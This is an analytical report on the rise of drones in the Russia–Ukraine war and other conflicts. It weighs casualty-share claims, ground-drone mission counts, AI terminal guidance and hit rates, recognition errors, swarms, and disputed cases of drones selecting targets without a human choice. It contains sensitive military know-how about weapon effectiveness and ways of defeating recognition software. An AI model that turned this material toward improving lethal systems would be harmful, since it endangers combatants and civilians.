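Medical records are the obvious alternative, but doctors often classify wounds by what entered the body. Ukraine's chief military surgeon, Kostiantyn Humeniuk, said that shrapnel caused 81.3% of wounds and bullets 18.7%, as Batiuk (2025) reported in *Chief surgeon of Ukrainian Armed Forces*. The shrapnel figure doesn't confirm the 80% figure, because shrapnel also comes from artillery shells, mortar bombs and mines. Local evidence can also mislead. Two months before Humeniuk's statement, medics in one area had told reporters that they had not treated a gunshot wound for months, yet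 bullets still caused almost a fifth of wounds across the whole army.

Several people have offered more direct estimates, and they vary a good deal:

| Who gave the estimate | Drone share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Russian military doctors, March 2025 | Over 75% | About 6,000 wounded Russian soldiers, in static fighting |
| Medical commander of Ukraine's eastern and southern front | Over 50% | Injuries, up from 25% at the end of 2023 |
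| An unnamed medical facility near Pokrovsk, 2025 | 70% | Injuries to soldiers and civilians, from FPV attacks along roads |
| Chief doctor of one Ukrainian battalion | About 90% | Injuries, all from FPV shrapnel |
| Ukraine's commander-in-chief, February 2026 | About 60% | Firepower used at the front, not casualties |

The Russian survey is probably the best of these. It has a large sample, and it appeared in a journal published by the Russian defence ministry, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of Ukrainian drones. According to IStories' *Three Quarters of Russian Military Injuries in Positional Warfare Are From UAVs* (2025), another 20% of the men blamed artillery and 4% small arms. But the doctors could only interview survivors, so the survey will overstate drones' share of all casualties if a direct hit from a shell is more likely to kill than a small drone's charge,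 and understate it if drones return to finish off wounded men.

The Pokrovsk figure is much weaker. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* attributes it to an electronic-warfare specialist who did not name the facility. The 90% figure comes from The Kyiv Independent and describes a battalion in an area where Russian drones target evacuation teams. The commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, was not speaking about casualties. The headline figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Combat Drone Effectiveness Jumps From 4% to 33%* are for yet another measure, the share of effective fire that he credited to one grouping of drone units.

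Ukraine's own totals also suggest that drones caused less than 80% of Russian casualties. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drones killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (2026). The General Staff claimed more than 400,000 Russian casualties that year, which would put the drone share at roughly 60%. The share on Ukraine's data could be somewhat higher, because the General Staff's total presumably also includes lighter wounds.

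Drones' share of casualties can rise even if drones become no deadlier. Suppose drones cause 100 casualties in a month and everything else causes 300, so the drone share is 25%. If the guns then run short of shells and casualties from other causes fall to 100, the drone share rises to 50%, although drones have hurt as many people as before. Something similar happened in Ukraine. The Economist's *Engines of war* cites the view of RUSI, a London defence institute, that drones overtook artillery partly because Ukraine was short of guns and explosive charges. It also describes drones and artillery working together. An FPV drone may stop a vehicle that artillery then destroys, and whoever fills in the report has to decide which weapon to credit.

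Under Ukraine's "e-points" scheme, units earn points for documented results and exchange the points for equipment. This favors drone pilots, who film their attacks anyway. Fedorov's ministry counted 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, all with video, then 105,800 in January 2026 and 200,218 in June. Video makes it hard to invent a hit, but a unit could still count one vehicle twice or report a lightly wounded soldier as a serious casualty.

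The number of soldiers hit has not always risen with the number of strikes. Ukraine claimed to have hit 16,262 Russian soldiers in July 2025 and 33,019 in December, according to Forces News' *Drone kills*. For the first half of 2026, the ministry claimed 193,500 killed or seriously wounded, or about 32,000 a month. Monthly strikes nearly doubled over those six months, but claimed casualties did not rise above their December level. Perhaps more of the strikes were on equipment, or fewer soldiers were out in the open. Either way, the number of strikes is a misleading measure of how much more harm drones were doing.

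UN human rights monitors have less of a stake in the numbers and verify civilian casualties themselves. They found that casualties from short-range drones rose steadily in late 2023 and early 2024, spiked in July 2024 and reached a record in April 2025 (UN News, 2025). The evidence leaves little doubt that drones became the main cause of wounds on much of the front between 2023 and 2025, but it does not support a figure as exact as 80%. A yearly growth rate based on one captain's estimate would mean very little.

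### Supply runs and evacuation

In the spring of 2022, soldiers used small drones mostly for observation. According to Ifri's chronology, FPV drones began attacking in early 2023, and heavy bomber drones were also carrying supplies by 2024. Crews use the Vampire, a heavy bomber, to fly sacks of ammunition, food and water weighing about 15 kilograms to trenches at night. Others use it to lay mines where they expect infantry to approach. Molloy puts its price at about $20,000, which is high for a drone but far less than the cost of a truck and its crew.

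Ground drones came later and have spread faster. Fedorov said in February 2026 that evacuations of wounded soldiers by ground drone had been isolated events six months earlier (Hubina, 2026, *Ukrainian ground robots carry out over 7,000 missions per month*). A ground drone evacuated one of the soldiers Reuters interviewed, a drone pilot, after an FPV drone glanced off his helmet and exploded by his leg.

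The monthly figures for ground drones are the most complete series for any drone in this war. They come from Ukraine's defence ministry, through its own *Robots at work* (2026), NDTV's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Carry Out 24,500 Missions This Year* (2026) and Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

| Month | Ground-drone missions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,900 |
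| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 |
| June 2026 | 16,664 |
| August 2026 | 25,143 |
| October 2026 | 31,398 |

From January to October the number grew by about 17% a month, a pace that would increase it nearly sevenfold in a year. The number of units using ground drones also rose from 67 in November to 167 in March, so part of the growth came from new users rather than heavier use of each machine. Better record-keeping may also explain part of it. Units earn e-points for each successful mission they log in Delta, the army's battlefield map, so a brigade that used to leave its supply trips unreported now has a reason to record them.

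Nearly all of these trips are deliveries. Tencore, which has supplied the army with more than 4,000 ground drones, says only a very small number of them fight (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*). The admission is more believable because a manufacturer would normally want to advertise combat use. Small Wars Journal reports that battery life and ammunition still limit the armed versions, and that a ground drone costs $10,000 to $30,000.

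Russia also uses ground drones, though it is hard to say how many. In November 2026, Ukrainian officials said they had hit more than 4,000 of them since January. Vivdych (2026) pointed out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that the General Staff's separate tally was 3,213 since the start of the full-scale invasion. The first figure is larger but covers a much shorter period, so the two offices must be counting different things. "Hit" may include damaged vehicles, or count one vehicle several times.

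### Strikes behind the front

Ukraine calls attacks between roughly 20 and 200 kilometres behind the front "middle strikes". Few of its weapons could previously reach that zone cheaply, because artillery mostly falls short and long-range missiles are too scarce to use on a fuel truck. Ukraine now has drones for these strikes, such as the Hornet and the FP-2. In May 2026, Ukraine's Azov Corps published video of Hornets hunting supply vehicles around Mariupol, up to 160 kilometres behind the front. The FP-2, a version of a long-range drone, gives up range to carry a 107-kilogram warhead.

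Zelensky said in early May that strikes beyond 20 kilometres had doubled since March and quadrupled since February. The Centre for Information Resilience, an outside group that works from published images and video, tracked a 300% increase in attacks on Russian air-defence and electronic-warfare systems in March and April, with nearly 80 targeted. That increase is at least consistent with Zelensky's claim. These figures cover only a few months of growth from a low base, which is too short a period to calculate a sensible yearly rate.

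The data on long-range drones are better. By Molloy's count, Ukraine launched 110 of them in January 2024 and 7,000 in March 2026, a nearly sevenfold increase per year. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 9,418 Ukrainian drones in May 2026. Both governments have a reason to prefer large numbers, Ukraine to show its reach and Russia to show that its air defences work.

Far fewer drones arrive than take off, so the number of launches is a poor guide to how many get through. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Around 4,000 Ukrainian drone strikes recorded on Russian territory in 2025* (2025) counted about 11 drones a day that struck a target or crashed. Molloy reports that launches rose fivefold during that year and puts the total at about 30,000 long-range sorties, or seven to eight for each recorded arrival. The comparison is rough, since Russian censorship hides some strikes and some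 launches were probably decoys.

Russia has been improving its long-range drones as well as building more of them. Ukraine's prime minister forecast that Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones in November 2026 (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). These drones fly faster than the propeller version and are harder to shoot down. However, the forecast came from a government that was asking for more air defence.

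### Sea drones and satellite links

Ukraine attacked the port of Sevastopol with explosive sea drones in October 2022. By the end of 2024, some of its sea drones carried anti-aircraft missiles, and Ukrainian military intelligence said one had shot down a Russian helicopter. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a move from isolated, improvised raids to operations that combine sea drones with aircraft and missiles. Nobody publishes a monthly count of sea-drone missions, so the change is hard to measure.

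Many of these newer jobs depend on satellites. Hills can block an ordinary radio link, but a drone with a satellite terminal sends its video up to a satellite, which relays it through a ground station and the internet to a pilot who could be hundreds of kilometres away. SpaceX's Starlink network is cheap and fast enough for live video, and very hard to jam. Ukraine has tens of thousands of Starlink terminals across all uses. Some drone crews use a simpler method and fit a SIM card, so that the drone connects through Ukraine's mobile phone network.

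Russian forces used Starlink too, until they lost almost all access to it in early 2026. They have no comparable system. Rob Lee, who studies the Russian military at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told The Kyiv Independent that the loss was game-changing. Drone performance can fall as well as rise, in this case because it depended on a network that neither army owns.

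### Drones in other wars

Drones did much of the destruction in at least one war before Ukraine. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 they accounted for about 45% of the armoured vehicles, artillery and air-defence systems lost, according to Ifri's *Design, Destroy, Dominate*, which puts their share of losses in Ukraine at 60–70% by 2025. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the one for Ukraine covers all categories of loss and a far larger war with much stronger air defences. If taken at face value, they imply that the share grew by just under 8% a year, using the midpoint of the Ukraine range, which makes the change look less sudden than it does in a count that begins in 2022.

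Azerbaijan had bought its drones abroad, and in a war that lasted 44 days it had little time to redesign anything. The same distinction, between using finished drones and improving them, separates most of the other recent wars:

| War | Main drones | Origin of the designs | Changes during the fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Bayraktar TB2, one-way attack drones | Turkey, Israel | Few |
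| Myanmar, since 2021 | Converted farm and consumer drones | Local workshops, Chinese parts | Many |
| Sudan, since 2023 | Large surveillance and strike drones | Iran, Turkey, China | Few by the users |
| Syria, late 2024 | FPV and small fixed-wing drones | Mostly local workshops | Some |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | One-way attack and small armed drones | Largely Israel and Turkey | Almost none |
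| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Shahed and related types | Iran | Some, mostly between rounds |

In Sudan, the army has flown Iranian and Turkish drones against the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that has Chinese-made ones. Several investigations have traced the group's drones to the United Arab Emirates, which denies supplying them. In May 2025 the group attacked Port Sudan, hundreds of kilometres from the front, with drones for days. This was a large change for Sudan, but it came from importing drones that had already been developed elsewhere.

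The drone war in Myanmar has been more like the one in Ukraine, with each side adapting to the other, but with far less money and a slower supply of parts. After the military coup of 2021, resistance groups converted crop-spraying and camera drones to drop bombs, made parts on 3D printers, and used the drones in large numbers in an offensive in October 2023. The army then bought Chinese drones and jammers and won back much of the advantage. In Syria, the rebels who took Damascus in December 2024 had spent years building their own drones in Idlib, and reportedly had some help from Ukrainian intelligence.

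India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones in a single night, and Pakistan said it shot down dozens of Israeli-made Harop drones. Both armies had clearly adopted drones on a large scale, but the fighting was too short for either to revise its drones based on how they performed.

Iran designs its own drones, and others have copied them. In the 12-day war of June 2025, it launched more than 1,000 drones at Israel, which said it stopped almost all of them. In March 2026, Iran fired hundreds of Shaheds at Gulf states. Just Security writes that the air defences there worked as designed but quickly used up their missiles. The Kyiv Independent puts the damage to American facilities in the Gulf at more than a billion dollars. The results were very different, and much of that seems due to the targets and the defences, since the Shahed itself changed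 much less in those nine months.

A country can also import a design and then improve it. Russia bought Shaheds from Iran in 2022, along with the technology to make them, and now mass-produces its own versions in Tatarstan. Even the jet-powered version derives from a model Iran displayed in 2023. The United States recovered Shaheds from Ukraine and produced a cheap copy called LUCAS within months. Fast adoption is therefore common, but continuous revision during combat is much rarer, and the clearest example outside Ukraine and Russia is probably Myanmar.

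Counts of the countries that own drones measure only adoption, and they measure it poorly. Molloy reports that more than 40 countries had armed drones in 2024 and that 118 have them "today", in a study that runs to mid-2026. Dozens of armies already had armed drones in 2024, so it would be extraordinary for the number to nearly triple in about two years. More likely, the two counts are based on different definitions of an armed drone, and the second may include small quadcopters carrying grenades.

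### Armed groups

Governments can block sales of military drones such as the Reaper to drug cartels, but almost anyone can buy a camera quadcopter. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. The 21-fold increase in 2021 started from only five attacks, but the number then roughly doubled each year, assuming the second half of 2023 was like the first.

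Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion, its force of foreign volunteers, to learn to fly FPV drones. Those reports appeared in 2025, well after drone attacks in Mexico had multiplied, so training in Ukraine cannot explain the early growth. Kempkey and colleagues think the fighting there could still teach such groups how to fly under jamming and fit drones into an attack, practical knowledge that online instructions do not provide. They conclude that the transfer so far has been of human skill, not knowledge of AI.

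Surgeons have recorded a change in injuries since drones arrived in the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara where jihadist groups are fighting several governments. Roadside bombs mostly injure the legs and pelvis, but drones attack from above or from the side, and *The Evolution of Terrorism‐Related Injuries in the Sahel* describes a shift towards wounds of the head, neck and arms, often with severe burns. Few armies or armed groups in the region publish reliable figures, so hospital evidence may be the best available record of how quickly drones are spreading there.

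## How much of the flying, aiming and choosing do machines now do?

By late 2026, both armies in Ukraine used software to fly drones for most of their route and to steer them through the last few hundred metres. People still chose nearly all the targets. Russia seems to have started launching drones that choose a final target by themselves within an area set by its planners, and Ukraine has been testing similar ones. Public evidence about any single attack is thin, and much of it comes from one side.

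### Recognising, locking on and steering

A drone's camera produces around 30 pictures a second. Recognition software searches each picture for patterns that resemble its training examples and puts a box around every match, with a label and a score, such as "tank, 0.85". Developers set the minimum score, or threshold, for a match to count. Lowering the threshold helps the software find tanks under camouflage nets but also makes it report more bushes as tanks. Reducing both errors takes better training pictures or a better camera. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, said that detection quickly becomes unreliable when the target is only a few pixels across.

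Locking on is a simpler problem. Once the pilot has marked a vehicle, the software only has to find the same patch of the image a thirtieth of a second later, close to where it was. It keeps updating the patch because the vehicle looks larger and different as the drone gets closer. Tracking can fail if the vehicle drives behind a house or close to a similar vehicle.

The drone steers by making constant small corrections. If the vehicle drifts left in the picture, the drone turns left. A moving vehicle is harder to hit because the drone has to aim ahead of it. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS describes one system that can hit vehicles moving at up to 64 km/h and another, the widely used VGI-9, that can hit them at up to 80 km/h. Both figures come from people in the industry.

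Once locked on, the drone doesn't need a radio link, so jamming no longer stops it. The portable jammers that Russian troops place near valuable equipment cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. Bondar reports that recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of about 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. The pilot now has time to lock on well outside the jammed area, whereas a drone with the older range was already at its edge when the software could first recognise the target.

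Jamming that starts earlier is harder to deal with. The VGI-9 has a "cruise control" that holds height, speed and direction, without searching for a target, until the drone has crossed the jammed area and the pilot can take over again.

### Navigating by camera

A drone without satellite signals can use its camera to estimate its position in two ways. The first, visual odometry, measures how features on the ground shift from one picture to the next and adds up the movements, so errors accumulate. With a hypothetical error of 2% of the distance flown, the drone would be 200 metres off after 10 kilometres and 2 kilometres off after 100. The second compares the view below with stored satellite images. A good match gives the drone's position directly and removes the accumulated error, but water and fresh snow have few features to match.

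Long-range drones need autonomous navigation most. Ukraine's must cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border, often following a route of more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. The Lyutyi reportedly carried out up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, but a person still steered most of its final approaches when Bondar wrote. This is nearly the reverse of an FPV drone with terminal guidance, which a person flies most of the way before software takes over at the end.

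Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes image-matching navigation systems for Ukrainian drones, told Euromaidan Press that the neural network is only "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well". The others include pressure sensors, flight controllers and the software that combines their readings.

Ground drones have made the clearest progress since then. In March 2025, CSIS described self-driving ground drones as a problem that Ukrainian companies had not yet tackled. In October 2026, a regiment of the National Guard's Khartiia corps sent one on a supply mission near Kharkiv, and it drove 19 kilometres by itself, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). Five weeks later, the same outlet's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) announced the "world's first AI-controlled UGV mission", involving a different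 brigade and a module made by Tencore. The earlier report casts doubt on that claim, unless "AI-controlled" has a narrower meaning there.

Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) reports that, according to combat units' statistics, Tencore's module saves more than 30% of ground drones. This is plausible because a ground drone easily loses its radio link behind a hill and sits there until somebody destroys it. But Tencore is about to mass-produce the module, and part of the saving could come from units trying it on safer roads.

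### The CSIS study and its hit rates

Most of the numbers people quote about AI in Ukrainian drones come from Bondar's study, which drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She concluded that AI had improved separate tasks, such as analysing video, recognising targets and flying the final approach, but that nobody had combined them into a fully autonomous weapon, and people still made the decisions to attack.

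Her most quoted finding is that autonomous navigation, in practice mainly terminal guidance, raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. The average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the hit rate, so it is five at a 20% hit rate and 1.25 at 80%. A commander who wants to be fairly sure of a hit needs more. If each attempt is independent, the chance that *n* drones all miss is (1 − hit rate)ⁿ. The last column below gives the smallest number of drones that reduces this chance to 10% or less.

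| Who or what flies the final approach | Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, CSIS's baseline | 10–20% | 5–10 | 11–22 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | 4–7 |
| Software | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 | 2 |

The row for skilled pilots also comes from Bondar's interviews, though people who quote her tend to leave it out. The hit rate with the software is 3.5 to 8 times an average pilot's and 1.4 to 2.7 times a very good pilot's. Much of the benefit therefore comes from making ordinary pilots as good as the best ones or somewhat better, which matters a lot to an army short of trained people. An instructor told Bondar that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in hours or even minutes.

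Bondar's summaries of the improvement are not quite consistent. She writes that strikes become "three to four times more likely to succeed", which fits only the 20% end of the baseline range. She also writes that one or two drones can often do what took eight or nine, which implies a baseline of 11 to 13%. Both baselines fall within the range her interviewees gave, but the lower one makes the improvement look nearly twice as large.

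Terminal guidance would pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate by far less than reported. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told Bondar that its module costs about $50 to $100. Adding a $100 module to a $400 FPV drone raises the price by a quarter, so the cost per hit stays the same if the hit rate also rises by a quarter, from 15% to about 19%. At a 75% hit rate, the cost per hit would fall from about $2,700 to about $670.

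Bondar says that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the hit rates. Their agreement is some evidence, but it can't replace a controlled comparison. Units may save the more expensive drones for their best crews, or for clear days and large targets. The interviewees may also have counted differently. Suppose 30% of drones are lost before the pilot finds anything to lock on to, and 75% of the rest hit. Counting from lock-on gives a hit rate of 75%, but counting from launch gives about 52%. Some interviewees also sell the modules, and even honest soldiers remember successes better than drones that vanished.

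There was also little experience to draw on. In 2024, Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, or about one in 200.

Hits also differ in how much damage they do. The operators described a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone will probably reach the tank but not necessarily its thin rear armour. A skilled pilot who hits less often but picks the weak spot could destroy as many tanks.

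Ukraine's own totals allow a rough check on the baseline. Dividing the defence ministry's 819,737 successful strikes in 2025 by that year's reported output of 3 million to 4.5 million FPV drones gives a rate of 18 to 27%. This is too high for FPV drones alone, because reusable bombers made some of the strikes, and it doesn't account for drones still in storage. Still, it suggests that the army-wide average was much closer to Bondar's figure for human pilots than to her figure for software.

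A proper test of terminal guidance would be simple to design. The same crews would fly drones with and without the module, chosen at random before each flight, and the count would include every launch. No such trial seems to be public, though either army could have run one without publishing it.

### What changed by late 2026

Terminal guidance has become an ordinary product. In late 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's Lupynis drone, whose software takes over for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). At a test near Kyiv, a pilot flew one towards a moving car and selected the car as the target. The software locked on, and the drone flew to the car while the pilot's hands were off the stick. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but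 the most generous reading of the CSIS figures gives an eightfold improvement.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting from that August, says both sides were using machine vision at scale only for the last stage, after an operator had chosen the target. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) likewise concluded in September that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator.

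Software has spread more slowly into choosing targets, mainly, it seems, because it still makes too many mistakes in recognising them. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could spot, including tanks in open fields, even after training on a lot of footage of them. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* reports that in 2025 the defence ministry said Avengers, its software for analysing drone video, found about 70% of enemy equipment and took 2.2 seconds per object. That is very useful to an analyst with hundreds of feeds to watch, because a missed tank may turn up in the next feed and the analyst can dismiss false alarms.

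False alarms matter much more in a weapon that attacks by itself. Suppose a drone passes over 100 vehicles, of which 5 are tanks, and its software detects 70% of the tanks and mistakes 2% of the other vehicles for tanks. On average, it will correctly label 3.5 tanks and mislabel 1.9 other vehicles. If it attacks everything it labels a tank, about a third of its attacks will be on the wrong vehicle. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general and gets worse where there are few targets among many civilians.

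Companies sometimes quote their software's confidence in its answers, which is different from how often those answers are right. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty, and demonstrated it on pictures of vehicles with a percentage above each. Those percentages are confidence scores. A model can give a high score to a wrong answer, especially when an image shows something missing from its training pictures, such as a familiar field under snow. Russia has apparently tried to exploit this weakness. After Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airbases in June 2025, Russia painted aircraft differently and laid tyres on them, according to Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War.

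Fresh training data is the obvious remedy, and Ukraine has more of it than almost anyone. Its drones produce over 50,000 video streams a month. By early 2025 the Avengers team was letting approved companies train models on selected footage inside a protected system. The team also kept a separate set of test pictures, showing tanks in different colours, in bushes and under nets, so that developers could not score well just by memorising the training set.

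In 2026 the ministry expanded this into the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where companies can train and test models on battlefield data. The then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in May 2026, after meeting the head of the American software company Palantir, that partners would get real data from a modern war and Ukraine would get autonomous systems sooner, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). It is unclear how much the Dataroom has improved recognition. A yearly score on the same hidden test pictures would be one of the best measures of progress in this field, but the ministry does not appear to publish one.

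### Russian drones that may choose their targets

Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera, an AI module and a radio link to June 2025. In October 2025, Ukrainian troops near Pokrovsk intercepted a V2U, a smaller drone that Frontliner says can identify and select targets on its own. The Geran-4, a drone with machine vision, followed in 2026.

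The computers in these drones are ordinary. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian autonomous guidance can run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer, or on a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. She adds that Russia began this work in 2023 and that some designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. If that is right, Russia took about two years to develop the V2U, which is quick for a weapon. It helped that the chips and much of the vision software already existed for civilian uses.

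Stepanenko gave Euromaidan Press a more conservative account, saying that Russian operators still had to pick the target but that the drones were getting better at pursuing it afterwards. The accounts may describe different models, or the same models at different times. Captured hardware is also easy to misinterpret, because a camera and a small computer look much the same whether the software uses them to navigate, to track a target or to choose one.

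### Swarms

The drones in a swarm share information and divide up the work. Fifty drones launched at once are not a swarm if each has its own pilot or flies a fixed route. In March 2025, CSIS found only small experiments in Ukraine and no true swarms.

Small drone swarms have been used in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from a local company, Swarmer, more than 100 times. A typical group was one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, and the largest used in combat was eight drones. Soldiers set the target area, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. Such a mission needed three people instead of nine. These groups are far smaller than the swarms of hundreds in military forecasts, and there seems to be no public confirmation of combat use on that scale.

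Large groups of drones have flown together in tests for years. In 2016 the US military released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets over California, and they flew in formation. In a 2021 exercise run by the American research agency DARPA, one person supervised a swarm of more than 100 air and ground drones, some of them simulated. Researchers at Oregon State University estimated that the supervisor was overloaded only about 3% of the time. In 2022 a team at Zhejiang University in China flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest using only the cameras and computers they carried. But none of these groups faced an enemy jamming the links between its drones. A swarm depends on those links, so it lacks some of the protection that a single drone has when it flies without transmitting.

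The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 flew in a group of about six and emitted no radio signals, according to Meduza. They might have stayed together by tracking one another visually, or they might equally have followed the same programmed route.

### Drone races as a cleaner test

Racing is about the closest thing to a controlled trial of drone software, because the drones fly the same course against the clock and the results don't depend on manufacturers' accounts. In 2019 the aerospace company Lockheed Martin offered a million-dollar prize for a self-flying racing drone. The winner, from Delft University of Technology, took about 12 seconds to complete a course that a professional pilot then flew in 6.

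Four years later, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported in *Nature* that their system Swift, which flew using an onboard camera and motion sensors, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its best race was about half a second faster than any of the humans'. They trained it largely in simulation, by trial and error, and corrected the simulation with data from real flights. In April 2025, another Delft drone, using a single forward-looking camera, beat former world champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi.

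In about four years, software went from flying half as fast as a professional pilot to flying slightly faster, an improvement of 20% a year relative to human pilots. The figure is rough because the courses and pilots were different, but it is still better evidence of technical progress than anything from the front. It also makes CSIS's hit rates easier to believe, since software that can outfly champions through a series of gates can probably outfly a tired soldier with a two-second video delay.

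However, the races test only flying. The gates are large, bright and stationary, and the software knows their order. Swift could not recover from a collision, though the human pilots sometimes could, and a change in lighting could disrupt its vision. None of the races required a drone to tell a real gate from a fake one.

### Claimed attacks without a human choice

Showing that a weapon chose a target in combat requires evidence that it was able to, that the function was switched on, and that the function led to the particular attack. Most claimed cases have evidence only that the weapon was able to choose a target.

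| Case | Best public evidence | Main gap | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Report by UN experts, photographs of wreckage | No sign that the autonomous mode was on | Weak |
| Ukraine, 2023 | Statement by a manufacturer | No particular attack | Weak |
| Chasiv Yar, around mid-2024 | A report published two years later | Unconfirmed | Weak |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Computers, stored images and code from wreckage | People had chosen the site; Ukraine did the analysis | Fairly strong on the final target |
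| Crimea, 2026 | Ukrainian minister's own statement | No details of results | Fair, for tests only |
| Kyiv, December 2026 | Ukrainian officials' accounts of attacks under jamming | Other explanations remain | Moderate |

The Libyan case rests on a few sentences in the 2021 report by a UN panel of experts. The panel wrote that "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating troops. This wording does not specify which of them attacked whom. The panel then said the Kargu-2 was programmed to attack without a data link, which describes what the drone could do rather than how it was used. Photographs of wreckage show that the Kargu-2 was in Libya but cannot show which mode it was in, and the panel did not identify anyone it killed.

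In October 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Saker was in a position to know, but it was selling the drones and described no incident that anyone could check. The claim about a test at Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, became public in June 2026, two years after the test. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukrainian forces switched drones to a "Terminator mode" in which they killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight. If true, this would be the most serious of the early cases because the targets were people, but it rests on one unconfirmed report.

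On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Investigators found that the Molniyas used against the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian experts said that one computer was unencrypted and held pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the software had been trained to attack. They concluded that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, where the software was to pick out a propane tank.

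The code is the most important part of this evidence. A missing antenna only rules out remote control by radio, and any drone that navigates by camera would carry terrain pictures. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module was its own, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), but that does not establish what the module was doing. New York Times reporters saw two other drones with the same computer. Meduza points out that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the analysis of the code comes only from Ukrainian officials and experts.

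Bondar called the gas station strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths, which seems fair. Two other accounts go further. Ruberry (2026) is titled *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, and Dubow (2026) writes in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that the drone determined targets on its own. But a person had chosen the gas station. Under the American definition, the drone was an autonomous weapon only if a tank inside the station counts as a separate target rather than just a place to aim at.

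The drone also never reached the tank. Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times that it crashed into a wall while navigating towards the gas station. The three people died because the software failed at flying, and nothing suggests that it had selected them as targets.

Ukraine's own tests have attracted less attention. Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Officials seldom volunteer this about their own army, so there is little reason to doubt the tests took place. Nobody had reported any deaths from them by late August.

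The most recent claims that drones are choosing their own targets concern Kyiv. Russia sent roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at the city in daylight over 48 hours at the start of December 2026, according to an analyst cited by Kryzhanivska. One damaged a car park beside the opera house, as well as the German embassy opposite. Another hit the roof of a shopping centre and killed at least four people. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on military technology, blamed the scattered hits on onboard systems that chose targets after jamming cut off the drones' other guidance. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, adds that, by his account, the standard programming keeps a drone searching for a target as long as it has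 fuel, while another version has it strike anywhere.

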